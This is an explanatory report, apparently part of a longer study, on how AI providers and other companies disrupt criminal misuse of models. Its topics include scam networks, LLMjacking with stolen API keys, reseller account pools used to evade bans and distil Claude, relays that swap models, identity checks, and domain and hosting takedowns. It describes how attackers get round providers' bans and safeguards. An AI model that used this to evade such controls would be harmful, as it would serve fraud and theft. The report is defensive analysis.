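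Information sharing is the main answer to this problem, because it lets several companies act on the same operation. The Cambodian case shows why this is useful when each company sees different parts of an operation. WhatsApp carries the conversations between scammers and victims, while OpenAI could see the scammers preparing and translating messages. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that the network combined fake romances with investment fraud, false gambling winnings and threats from people posing as police. OpenAI banned the network's accounts, sent indicators to other companies and the authorities, and took unspecified steps to make it harder for the network to return. The scammers' messages suggested that they had contacted hundreds of people, some of whom lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify the losses.

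The operation also had staff, debts and recruitment adverts, and some of its workers may have been trafficked. If criminals are holding people against their will in a building in Cambodia, a chatbot company can only tell the police what it knows.

The information companies share also goes out of date at different speeds. An email address used once is worthless to the next provider, and a rented server may be gone in a week. A description of how a group works lasts longer, since changing a method takes more effort than changing an address. Some of the most useful information isn't about AI. In a scam that OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) calls "Date Bait", the scammers seem to have relied heavily on targeted social media adverts to attract people. The platform that sold those adverts could have cut off the supply of victims even if the scammers had replaced ChatGPT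 the same day.

### Watching an account instead

Criminals learn from a ban that the provider has noticed them. If they come back better disguised, the provider may lose sight of people it could previously observe. While an account stays open, the provider can still see what they are building, which victims they have chosen and sometimes who they work with. If the account supports a wrapper, the provider could also see each new jailbreak the seller tries and use those examples to improve its model's refusals for everyone.

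Anthropic may have done something like this with a Chinese group that used Claude for nine months in attacks on Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases. Anthropic writes that it "implemented additional monitoring" and shared intelligence with the authorities, but it doesn't mention a ban. It also doesn't specify whether the monitoring covered the group's own accounts, so the case is weak evidence at most.

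One objection to watching criminals before banning them is that the provider keeps helping them in the meantime. The harm can come quickly. When a Russian-speaking developer wrote malware with Claude, samples appeared on VirusTotal within two hours, and the malware may already have reached victims by then. The dating apps sent nearly 170,000 messages a day, so another week of observation would have meant more than a million more messages to paying users who were being deceived.

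A short delay before banning accounts is easier to justify than watching them indefinitely. If the provider bans the first account it finds, the operator can move to others that the provider has not yet linked to the service. Waiting a few days may let investigators find all the accounts and close them together. In the meantime, they can limit the harm by blocking the worst requests, though a sudden increase in refusals may warn the operator.

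Watching an account for longer before banning it makes sense mainly when somebody will use the information to warn victims, seize servers or arrest people. Public figures suggest that police seldom ask Anthropic for such information. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received two government requests for the content of conversations, covering eight accounts, and 20 requests for other data, covering 55 accounts. It also received seven requests to preserve data from 29 accounts. It banned 1.45 million accounts in the same six months. These figures exclude information that Anthropic volunteered, and most banned users were probably of no interest to the police. Even so, probably few bans lead to a criminal investigation that relies on Anthropic's records.

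### What the published cases count

The most detailed statistics on banned accounts come from Guru and colleagues at Anthropic, who studied 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough information to classify the user's methods under MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Users of 560 of the accounts (67%) had used AI to develop malware. Only 54 had used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a victim's network.

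The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts rated at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The score adds points for how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much damage happened or could have happened. The researchers chose addition because multiplication would give a score of zero to someone who had written working malware but had no known victim. This makes sense for deciding whom to investigate, but it means an account can score high without having caused any known damage.

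The rise may be real, since Guru and colleagues also saw more requests for work inside networks that attackers had already entered. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of it. A person who spends days directing an attack through Claude is also more likely to enter the sample than one who asks for a single script, because the longer attack leaves a fuller record. The study also counts each account as one actor, so someone who spread work across many accounts, as the ScopeCreep developer did, could appear many times, or not at all because each account held so little information.

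OpenAI counts networks instead, and says in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it had "disrupted and reported" more than 40 between February 2024 and October 2025. One network can contain many accounts, and the count includes covert political campaigns as well as scams and hacking. It also covers only the cases that OpenAI chose to publish. Comparing this number with Anthropic's millions therefore doesn't show which company enforces its rules more strictly.

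Both companies have reasons to publish cases that make them look watchful, and outsiders cannot inspect the ones they leave out. Anthropic says its September 2026 cases are not typical misuse and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. It does include failures, such as the dating characters that Claude played without refusing and an earlier surveillance system in Mali that kept running on local models after the ban. But the companies rarely report what criminals do after losing their accounts. An independent researcher could sometimes find out by checking whether a seller still advertises on the same forums or whether new versions of the malware appear. For the ransomware seller, even a simple record of forum posts before and after the ban would be better evidence of disruption than the ban itself.

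## Stolen keys and networks that resell access

A seller who keeps losing accounts to bans needs a steady supply of stolen keys or new accounts, which often come from networks that open them in bulk. A stolen key is useful immediately because it comes with a real customer's payment record and usage limits, but the customer may notice the charges and cancel the key. A network of fraudulent accounts takes more work to build, but it can keep operating when any one account is banned.

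### The origin of LLMjacking

The security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024, after its researchers saw criminals trying to run AI models on someone else's cloud account. Brucato (2024), in *LLMjacking*, traced the break-in to an outdated copy of Laravel, a framework for building websites. The intruders took cloud credentials from the system and used them to look for Claude, which Amazon hosts for its cloud customers. Their script tested credentials against ten AI services. It checked only which models each credential could reach and how much the thief could use, without producing any useful text.

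Sysdig also found signs of a reverse proxy, a program that lets many people send requests through a pool of credentials without seeing the credentials. The open-source version that Sysdig identified avoids Amazon keys from accounts that record prompts, so a company can deter some thieves by turning on that recording.

Brucato calculated a worst case for the victim's bill with Claude 2, using Amazon's limit of 500,000 tokens a minute (tokens are the word fragments by which providers charge), an average price of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens, and four regions:

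500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080 a day

This is a ceiling, since the thief would have to use the full allowance in every region around the clock.

Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reported a tenfold rise in requests in July 2024. CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate driving costs to over $100,000/day* reported that most of the prompts were for role-play and that many of the users were in countries under sanctions, such as Russia. Few of them seem to have wanted the stolen access to commit further crimes.

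### How keys leak

Many leaks start when a programmer writes a key into a program and then publishes the code. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), based on the company's scans of public code on GitHub, counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than the year before. The total includes secrets for databases and other supporting tools as well as for models. GitGuardian also found that companies' internal repositories were about six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets, which a thief can collect after breaking in. About 28% of the incidents it studied began outside code, in places such as Slack, where people paste keys to fix something urgently.

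Websites and phone apps also expose keys, because anyone can inspect the code sent to their device. In the forum post *~$2200 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from leaked client-side key*, one developer blamed the charges on a scanner that had found a key in a website's public code. Anthropic describes a French-speaking criminal who used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for keys and passwords.

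To catch keys before they become public, GitHub's Push Protection feature checks code as a programmer uploads it and blocks anything it recognises as a secret, usually from the key's format. GitGuardian found that keys from newer AI companies were much more likely to get through. GitHub also scans code that is already public and notifies the companies that issued the keys so they can revoke them. GitGuardian emails the programmer, and sent 2.5 million such alerts in 2025.

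An alert doesn't disable the key. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested secrets of all kinds that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. The Security Ledger (2026) attributes this largely to fear of outages. A company may not know which of its programs use an old key, and revoking it could take down a service that customers rely on. If the provider revokes the key automatically, the thief loses access sooner, but the company may have an outage without warning.

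### Who pays, and how long a stolen key lasts

Because the bill goes to the owner of the key, a small business can owe a ruinous amount before anyone reacts. In February 2026 a thief generated text and images with Google's Gemini using a key that belonged to three developers in Mexico, who usually spent $180 a month. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* puts the bill at $82,314.44 for 48 hours. The developers said online that Google had not offered to reduce it, according to Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*. Other victims may do better, since the developer with the $2,200 bill had seen Google staff help people in similar cases.

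A deleted key may keep working for a while because the provider has to pass the change to servers around the world. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, tested this by deleting keys and sending three to five requests a second until they all failed. The longest delay was about 23 minutes. The median over ten trials was about 16 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes*. Google first declined to fix the problem, then reopened the report in May 2026 as a top-priority bug.

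The Mexican developers' bill grew by about $1,700 an hour on average, so a 23-minute delay would cost about $660 at that rate. Noticing the theft later costs far more. A family tyre shop in Brazil ran up a bill of about $14,000 in June 2026. A relative wrote in *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026) that the charges took ten hours to appear and that Google's automatic warning came two hours after the attack. This is one victim's account, but any customer who relies on billing data will react too late if the data is ten hours old.

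A hard spending limit would cap the loss even if nobody noticed the theft. If the Mexican developers had set one at $500 a month, and Google had enforced it promptly, the theft could have cost them only a few hundred dollars. But a business that sets its limit too low may shut down its own product during a sudden rush of real customers.

Google has also reduced what a stolen key can do. The tyre shop's key was a Google Maps key, a type that websites often display in public code, and the family blamed Google for letting the same key work for Gemini. Since 19 June 2026, the Gemini API has refused unrestricted keys, meaning keys whose owners haven't limited them to particular services. This closes off an easy source of stolen access, but some honest customers struggled with the change. In *Email about "Secure your Gemini API access by Jun 19, 2026"*, one customer described searching every project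 without finding the key that Google's warning referred to.

Criminals can also use stolen keys themselves to commit other crimes. Anthropic found that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding ransoms, had taken AI keys from several victims. One suspected affiliate used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The provider would have seen this activity on a legitimate customer's account, and banning the whole account would have punished the victim.

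### A marketplace for stolen access

The 2024 attackers apparently meant to sell what they stole. By early 2026, researchers had traced stolen access to a site that sold it. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) describe setting up decoy AI servers for the company Pillar Security and recording 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026, about 972 a day. Automated scanners first searched the internet for AI servers that had no password. Two to eight hours later, on average, computers tied to a site called silver.inc checked which models were available on those servers and how good their answers were. The site then sold access to more than 30 model providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price. It advertised on Discord and Telegram, took PayPal and cryptocurrency, and ran on bulletproof hosting in the Netherlands.

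The evidence that silver.inc took part in testing the servers is stronger than the evidence that it ran the scanners. Cohen and Fogel inferred the link to the scanners from the timing, but they acknowledge that silver.inc may only have been reading public scan results. The 35,000 sessions aren't a count of thefts or of silver.inc's activity alone. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate attacker who seemed more interested in breaking into companies' internal systems.

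Many of the targets were companies' own servers running open-weight models. In such cases there may be no key to revoke and no model provider to complain to, so the owner has to add a password or disconnect the server. silver.inc was still selling access when Pillar published its findings.

### Networks of fraudulent accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how proxy services supply Claude to customers in China, where Anthropic doesn't sell it. A proxy service opens many accounts and spreads its customers' requests across them, using both Anthropic's API and the cloud companies that host Claude. When Anthropic bans an account, the service replaces it. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once.

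Anthropic published this account because three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had allegedly used such services for distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies often do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing it with Claude. Anthropic said the three companies had collected over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or fewer than 700 per account on average. It connected accounts through shared payment methods, network addresses and synchronised activity, and some details of the requests matched the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff.

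The campaigns in Anthropic's September 2026 report were larger. Between May and July, operators affiliated with Alibaba collected over 151 million exchanges through two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so several companies apparently used the same suppliers.

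At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from just over 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A provider can look for accounts that busy. But in another case, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts over ten days, or fewer than six per account per day. Many ordinary users send more than that, so Anthropic had to find what the accounts had in common.

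These are Anthropic's own findings about its competitors. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that Beijing has rejected claims in a US intelligence advisory that named six Chinese companies. The dispute doesn't much affect the evidence about the networks, because Anthropic can count accounts and requests more reliably than it can show who was behind them.

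### Who buys from resellers

Many customers of resellers only want a model that is blocked where they live, or training data for a rival model, so a reseller is not always a criminal service. *Real Money, Fake Models* found 17 unofficial sellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. The sellers were harder to trace than their customers, because individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Four of the services had closed by the time the study appeared.

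Criminals can buy from the same sellers. The studio behind the fake dating apps got much of its access through Chinese resellers and used them to rotate accounts. In another case, one reseller account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer was drafting a grant application for poxvirus research. Anthropic traced the account's logins to proxies it had already linked to a banned group of accounts.

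This mixing makes both detection and punishment less precise. A scammer's requests arrive among those of students and programmers, and a ban cuts everyone off. The students may have no other way to use the model, while the scammer can probably buy from another reseller the same day.

Customers also risk their own data, because a reseller can read everything that passes through its service. Some resellers save the conversations and sell them. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company SenseTime bought such transcripts for training, and that MiniMax ran its own proxy service through a shell company, apparently to collect them. The income from selling transcripts would let a reseller charge less for access than it costs to supply.

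### The cost of replacing accounts

A provider can't usually stop a reseller from opening new accounts, but it can make the business less profitable. If a reseller has N accounts, the provider bans a share b of them each day, and each replacement costs c, the daily upkeep is:

N × b × c

The replacement cost covers what the provider requires at sign-up, such as an email address, phone number and payment card, plus the labour or software to complete it.

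Suppose a reseller has 20,000 accounts and takes in $10,000 a day by selling access at half the official price. It spends $6,000 a day on usage, servers and support, which leaves $4,000 before the cost of replacing accounts. These figures are invented.

| Illustrative case | Banned per day | Cost per replacement | Daily upkeep | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | $3 | $1,200 | $2,800 |
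| Faster detection | 5% | $3 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Costlier sign-up | 2% | $8 | $3,200 | $800 |
| Both | 5% | $8 | $8,000 | –$4,000 |

Each account earns the reseller 20 cents a day before upkeep. If the provider bans 2% of accounts a day, an account lasts 50 days on average and earns $10, so the reseller can pay up to $10 for a replacement. If the provider bans 5% a day, the average account lasts 20 days and earns $4. An $8 replacement is therefore profitable at the 2% rate but loses money at the 5% rate, which is why faster detection and costlier sign-up work better together than apart.

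The reseller can respond by charging more. In the last row, it would break even if it raised prices by 40% and kept all its customers, and it would still be 30% cheaper than the official service. Customers who can't buy officially, because of where they live or because the provider has banned them, might pay more than the official price. So higher upkeep may raise prices for criminals before it puts any reseller out of business.

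A reseller can also send less traffic through each account, as Moonshot's supplier seems to have done. This should make each account harder to detect, which reduces b, but the reseller then needs more accounts to carry the same traffic, which increases N. The formula also assumes that the provider bans accounts steadily, a few at a time. If the provider closes a whole pool in one day, the reseller loses sales as well as accounts, unless it has a second pool ready, as the Alibaba operators did.

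The same arithmetic applies to stolen keys, with c as the cost of finding another working key. Revoking keys faster raises b. But c is probably low because thousands of new keys leak every day, and stopping programmers from publishing keys would do more to raise it.

### Cheaper models under the same name

A reseller can save money by mislabelling a model. One seller in *Real Money, Fake Models* charged the official GPT-5 price for answers that matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Across the 24 connections in that study, price did not predict how much accuracy customers lost.

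A later study of newer models found some sign that cheap sellers were worse. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays (services that forward requests to other companies' models) that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. They chose 25 questions for each model that cheaper models tended to get wrong, asked each question five times, and compared the relays' answers with the official ones. Seven of the ten low-price relays differed noticeably from the official service for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few relays, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if price made no difference. One low-price relay answered 41% of the Claude questions correctly, while the official service answered all of them correctly.

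A poor score doesn't prove that the relay swapped the model, since it may have changed the instructions or settings instead. The test can also miss a swap. When the researchers simulated a relay that replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, the test caught it only 4% of the time. When they repeated the tests on real relays 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of relay and model had gained or lost a warning flag. The researchers left out sellers that accept only cryptocurrency, so the study provides little evidence about the sellers that criminals are most likely to use.

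Wu and colleagues also found that five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. They could check the account balance at one of these relays, and it had charged for the extra tokens. A relay that advertises a discount may therefore cost more than the official service.

Substituting another model could help a reseller survive a wave of bans. If it runs short of Claude accounts, it can send some requests to a cheap open-weight model until it has replaced the accounts, and many customers wouldn't notice. No one has shown that resellers do this in response to bans. If they do, an outsider who sees the service still answering could wrongly conclude that the bans failed.

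### Identity checks and other barriers

Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents in April 2026. Under the rules in *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual must show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic may require the check when it sees signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail.

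Identity checks that match a face to a document make a reseller lose a larger share of its accounts and pay more to replace them. Someone with 20,000 accounts can't easily produce 20,000 faces and matching documents. But resellers could pay people to pass the checks for them, and criminals have already automated passing identity checks at other companies, so nobody outside the trade knows how much the checks add to resellers' costs.

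Identity checks also create a privacy risk for honest users. Anthropic's contractor, Persona, collects and holds the documents and selfies, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to decide an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't use them to train models. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* (2026) reports that Persona also creates a template of the user's face, which counts as biometric data. If that data leaks, users can't change their face as they would a password. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that Anthropic has not disclosed what share of users will face the check.

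Some people will fail the identity check for reasons unrelated to abuse. Anthropic doesn't accept digital licences or temporary paper documents, so a person waiting for a replacement licence may have no acceptable ID. Users get several attempts and can ask for help, but a journalist or dissident with good reasons to stay anonymous may leave.

Providers can target checks at the routes that resellers use most. In February 2026 Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters had exploited most often. These routes exist to help people with little money or an unusual need for access, so stricter checks also burden them.

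Payment checks involve a similar trade-off. The first pool of Alibaba accounts paid with virtual cards, which are card numbers that exist only online. A provider could refuse virtual cards or limit how many accounts can share one card. But many honest people use virtual cards to protect themselves from fraud, and a small company may pay for all its employees' accounts with one card.

When companies share indicators of a reseller's network, the reseller may have to replace accounts at several providers at once. But companies can also spread mistakes this way, and a person whom one company wrongly flags may have to appeal to several. IP addresses are especially risky to share. The Alibaba accounts used residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections, so an address on a shared list may belong to a household that knows nothing about the reseller.

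## Removing domains, servers and sales channels

When a model provider closes the accounts behind a criminal AI service, the seller usually keeps the website, server and Telegram channel, and can connect them to another model. Other companies control the website, server and channel. Some are contractually required to act on certain kinds of report, some act only under their own terms of service, and a few advertise that they ignore all complaints.

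### From an abuse report to a seizure page

Taking down a domain removes or changes the directory entry that leads browsers to a server. The server keeps running, so the seller can buy another domain and point it at the same machine.

A takedown normally starts with a report to the registrar that sold the domain name. ICANN, which coordinates domain names worldwide, has contracts with registrars and registries, and its *Advisory* explains how they should handle such reports. For a phishing page, the *Advisory* lists a screenshot, the name of the imitated company and the page's full address as examples of useful evidence. Without the full address, the registrar may see only a blank front page.

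The registrar then checks the page and its own records. In one of ICANN's examples, a new customer registered the domain five days earlier, and it hosts only a fake bank login. The registrar suspends the domain within two business days by setting a status code called clientHold, which takes the name out of the directory. It can also stop the customer from transferring the name to a more tolerant registrar.

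If the registrar does nothing, the reporter can go to the registry, which can suspend the domain directly with a status code called serverHold. But ICANN's contract also lets the registry forward the evidence to the registrar instead, so the report may go back to the company that ignored it. The reporter can also complain to ICANN, which can penalise a registrar but doesn't suspend domains itself.

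American Banker reports that registrars often refuse to act on fraud without a court order, because they worry about liability or don't think it is their job to judge. A court can bypass an unwilling registrar by ordering the registry to act. American Banker's *Feds seize website used in massive crypto scheme* describes how US prosecutors took over tickmilleas.com, a fake brokerage run from a scam compound in Myanmar, with a warrant that directed Verisign, the registry for .com, to send visitors to a government seizure notice. The legal grounds for such orders vary, but the order has to go to a company in the court's own country.

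### Which sites the rules cover

Since 5 April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registrars to act promptly to stop or disrupt "DNS abuse" when they have good evidence of it. DNS is the system of directories that browsers use to look up domain names. DNS abuse covers malware, botnets, phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting people from a real site to a fake one), and spam that delivers any of these.

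A site that only sells a criminal chatbot probably falls outside this definition. It doesn't trick visitors into giving up a password. Even if it supplies malware, the customer wants the file, whereas ICANN defines malware as software that runs without the user's consent. Phishing done with emails written on the site takes place in the victims' inboxes and usually on other domains, though a complainant could argue that the site is being "used for" phishing. The registrar NiceNIC tells its customers that general fraud allegations and most complaints about website content are not DNS abuse.

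ICANN requires registrars to act against a domain used to serve fake login pages or send commands to infected computers. This covers the phishing pages of a kit like EvilTokens, whatever its AI tools do. ICANN does not require registrars to take down a shop that only sells a chatbot, but they can suspend it under their own terms. They must also give the authorities a contact for reporting illegal activity.

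ICANN's rules apply only to generic domain endings such as .com and .top. Country-code endings have their own rules, and .ai, a natural choice for an AI product, is the country code of Anguilla, a Caribbean territory.

### What ICANN has enforced

ICANN opened 330 investigations in the first year of the new duties, according to its *Responses to the GNSO Council DNS Abuse Small Team* (2025). By April 2026 it had opened nearly 530, and NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement* relays ICANN's estimate that they contributed to action against more than 25,000 domains. Changing how one registry worked seems to have had a larger effect. ICANN took action against the registry for .top, which criminals have long favoured. The registry then built new systems for handling abuse, and ICANN reports that hundreds of thousands of domains were taken down as a result.

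Very few individual complaints lead to an investigation. ICANN (2026) reports 11,486 complaints alleging phishing between June 2025 and May 2026, but only 203 first notices to registrars. It resolved 202 phishing cases in that period, and in 136 of them the registrar suspended the domain. ICANN rejected 9,928 phishing complaints as invalid, though many of these were not false alarms. Of the rejected complaints, 45% concerned domains that were already suspended, and another 41% had no evidence that anyone had first reported the domain to the registrar or registry.

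These numbers are a poor measure of how much phishing the rules prevent. ICANN mostly hears about cases that a registrar has allegedly mishandled, and CADE's *ICANN updates data on DNS abuse enforcement* warns that a rise in cases could reflect more reports rather than better enforcement. More encouragingly, the share of abuse reports that led to successful action rose from 84% to 94% by the end of 2024, according to *ICANN’s anti-abuse measures look to be having the desired effect* by SIDN, which runs the Dutch domain .nl. But successful action can still come too late for victims. DNSRF, a group that monitors reports of phishing and malware, finds that most abuse takes place within about 24 hours of a domain's activation, so a registrar that takes two business days, as in ICANN's example, may suspend a phishing domain that the criminal has already abandoned. A two-day delay matters much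 less with a chatbot shop that expects to use the same name for months.

ICANN's strictest penalty for DNS abuse so far was its termination of Trustname, an Estonian registrar that marketed itself as "bulletproof". NetBeacon's *What TrustName's Termination Tells Us About DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026) reports that Trustname let customers who seriously broke its rules move their domains elsewhere instead of losing them. ICANN sent Trustname four breach notices between 10 June and 26 August 2026. One concerned a domain that Trustname confirmed as abusive on 11 July but did not suspend until 14 July, which ICANN judged "not prompt", according to Domain Incite. Trustname changed its procedures, but the median share of its domains reported for phishing rose from about 0.7% in January to about 10% in August, according to ICANN figures cited in CircleID's *ICANN Terminates Two Registrars as DNS Abuse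 and Compliance Failures Escalate*.

ICANN ended Trustname's accreditation in September 2026, the first time it had done this over DNS abuse. The penalty removes a registrar that protected criminals, but its customers keep their domains, which move to another registrar. Someone still has to report each abusive domain to the new registrar.

### What a sinkhole reveals

Investigators who gain control of a domain can point it to a seizure page, where visitors see that the service is gone, or to a sinkhole, a server that records who tries to connect without alerting them.

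With malware, most of the connections come from victims. An infected computer keeps contacting the domain for instructions, and the sinkhole records the computer's network address and the time but sends no criminal commands back. Microsoft passes these records to internet providers and national response teams, which can warn the owners. Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* reports that in a 2026 operation against two malware tools, Amadey and StealC, the company identified more than 18,000 victim computers and cut off the criminals' control of them. The malware stays on each computer until someone removes it.

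Some malware calculates new domain names as it runs, so that its operators can register one later if they lose the current one. If investigators work out the formula, the registry can create those names first and point them at a sinkhole. ICANN allows this at the request of the police and can approve it afterwards, so the operation doesn't have to wait.

If investigators redirected the domain of a criminal AI service, most visitors would be customers, along with some researchers and curious people. Their browsers might automatically send a login cookie, a small piece of data that identifies an account. Police who had also seized the seller's database could use the cookie to match a visitor to an order. Without the database, they would have mainly network addresses, which cautious customers hide with a VPN. The old prompts and payment records would still be on the seller's server.

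Criminals and their victims visit different pages of a phishing kit. Technology Record's *Microsoft leads global coalition in coordinated attack against Tycoon 2FA* reports that Microsoft and its partners seized 330 of the Tycoon 2FA kit's domains in 2026, some hosting control panels and others fake login pages. A sinkhole that replaced a control panel would record criminals, while one that replaced a login page would record people who had clicked on a phishing link.

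### Four domains that stopped LabHost

Criminals can replace phishing pages easily, so it helps to find an address that all the pages depend on. Customers of LabHost, a subscription service, created more than 40,000 websites imitating companies such as Amazon and Bank of America. Its systems held over a million stolen logins and nearly 500,000 payment cards. Its own site, lab-host.ru, ran on the network of a Russian company, where a US warrant has no force.

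In 2024 US investigators instead seized four domains that LabHost's software used to install fake websites and manage the theft of passwords. The domains had long, random-looking names, which customers never needed to type. The operators had registered all four with NameSilo, an American company. According to the Justice Department, seizing them shut down the whole platform. ICANN's abuse rules would not have helped, because the names ended in the country codes .co and .cc.

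By comparison, Microsoft seized 338 websites in its 2025 action against another phishing kit, RaccoonO365. The two kits were built differently, so the counts are not strictly comparable, but they show how much work a shared back end can save.

Police in other countries arrested dozens of LabHost's administrators and customers at the same time as the domain seizure. The seizure alone might have caused only a short outage, because an administrator who was still free could have registered four new domains and changed the software to use them, perhaps within hours.

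If customers of a criminal AI service install a program with a fixed back-end address, removing that address disables every installed copy, and the seller has to get an update to each customer. A chatbot that runs in the browser is easier to repair, because customers receive the new address when they next load the page.

### Hosting firms and instant websites

A hosting firm can do more than a registrar because it can switch off the server itself. It can also preserve a copy of the disk for the police before deleting anything, which would otherwise destroy evidence such as the seller's customer list and stored prompts, if the disk holds them. ICANN has no contract with hosting firms as such, so their duties come from national law and their own terms. Computer Weekly reported that Microsoft went to a British court when a British company turned out to be hosting the servers of RedVDS, which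 rented cheap virtual computers to criminals.

If the site uses a proxy or content-delivery network, which keeps copies of pages on servers around the world, outsiders may not know which firm hosts it. The network can stop serving the site, but the original server stays online and the seller can connect it to another network. The network's operator can often help more by telling the police or the hosting firm where the server is.

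Serverless platforms let customers run a web page or small program without renting a particular server. Someone can upload a page and get a working address, such as one ending in pages.dev, within minutes and often for free. EvilTokens, for example, relayed stolen login tokens through the cloud platform Railway, according to a Microsoft podcast (2026).

A registrar can't help with such pages. Cloudflare owns pages.dev, and suspending that name would take down every lawful project under it. CircleID's *Phishing Has Moved Below the Registrable Domain, but Abuse Policy Has Not*, by the head of the anti-phishing company PhishEye, examined 29,300 phishing links, domains and addresses first seen between July and October 2026. About 31% were on platforms of this kind, and four operators (Google, Cloudflare, Vercel and GitHub) hosted 83% of those. These figures depend on what public phishing feeds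 caught, but they suggest that better procedures at the four companies could reach about a quarter of the phishing in the sample.

Removing pages one at a time does little to keep a determined criminal offline. If a platform takes six hours to remove a page and the criminal needs five minutes to upload it again, a copy of the page will be online almost 99% of the time. Each removal still protects people who have already received phishing emails, because those emails link to the old address. The platform can do much better if it recognises the same files when someone uploads them again, or if it closes the criminal's account and others connected to it.

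### Shops on Telegram

Telegram can replace both the domain and the website. A seller posts adverts and prices in a channel and takes orders through a bot, an automated account. In the two WormGPT versions that Simonovich examined, the bot was also the chatbot. Outsiders can't get a registrar to remove such a shop, because its links use Telegram's own domain, t.me, which lawful channels also use.

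Telegram can delete the channel, the bot or the seller's account. If the bot is the product, deleting it interrupts the service immediately. But the seller's software runs on a server elsewhere, and the seller can connect it to a new bot in a few minutes.

Getting customers back is harder than setting up a replacement channel or bot. A Telegram bot can't start a conversation with someone who has never contacted it, so each customer has to find the replacement. A seller who lost a channel as large as WormGPT's without a backup would lose an audience that took months to build. Sellers can prepare by running a second channel or collecting email addresses. They can also sell in private groups, which are harder for both investigators and new customers to find.

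Deleting a channel also removes evidence. Investigators who report a channel before saving copies may lose the posts, the payment addresses and the names of people who publicly asked for help. If police arrest an administrator and gain access to the account, they can post their own notice there, which may frighten customers more than the channel disappearing.

### Microsoft's copyright notices

Microsoft uses a method it calls Statutory Automated Disruption to remove criminal servers without going to court each time. Richard Boscovich, a lawyer in the company's Digital Crimes Unit, explains it in an interview published by Microsoft. Investigators take malware apart and look for code from Microsoft's APIs. If they find it, Microsoft sends the hosting firm a notice under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, asking it to take down the server that controls the malware on the grounds that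 the criminals are infringing Microsoft's copyright.

Boscovich says hosting firms comply because the penalties are high. More precisely, a firm that doesn't promptly remove infringing material after a valid notice risks losing its legal protection from liability for its customers' copyright infringement.

The legal argument is less settled than Boscovich suggests. He says US courts ruled in the 2021 case between Google and Oracle that APIs can be copyrighted. An appeals court had ruled that in 2014, but in 2021 the Supreme Court only assumed it for the sake of argument and decided that Google's copying was fair use. This weakness may rarely matter, because criminals are unlikely to appear in court to contest the argument.

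The notices are most useful after a larger operation, when criminals try to rebuild. In 2025 Microsoft and its partners seized about 2,300 domains used by Lumma, malware that steals passwords. Microsoft then added Lumma to the programme to stop it from returning. Microsoft doesn't publish how many servers the notices have removed or how quickly, so outsiders can't measure how much they help.

The programme is better suited to crime kits than to wrappers. A phishing page that copies Microsoft's login screen gives the company an obvious copyright claim, and so might a kit that contains its code. A wrapper that sends prompts to Grok may contain none of Microsoft's material. The US law has no force abroad, but Microsoft shares its notices with foreign registries and security companies, which may act under their own contracts.

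### Virtualine and bulletproof hosting

Reports and copyright notices work only on companies that respond to them. Virtualine, which rented out servers and sold domain names, advertised that it wouldn't. The Justice Department's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026) quotes a September 2024 message in which Virtualine told a forum user that its servers were open to "all illegal/black hat activities" except child abuse material and terrorism. In March 2026 it offered a "protection plan" for customers who attracted an official police request. Virtualine would move the customer's server to a shell company with no visible connection to Virtualine and switch it back on, so the request wouldn't keep the customer offline.

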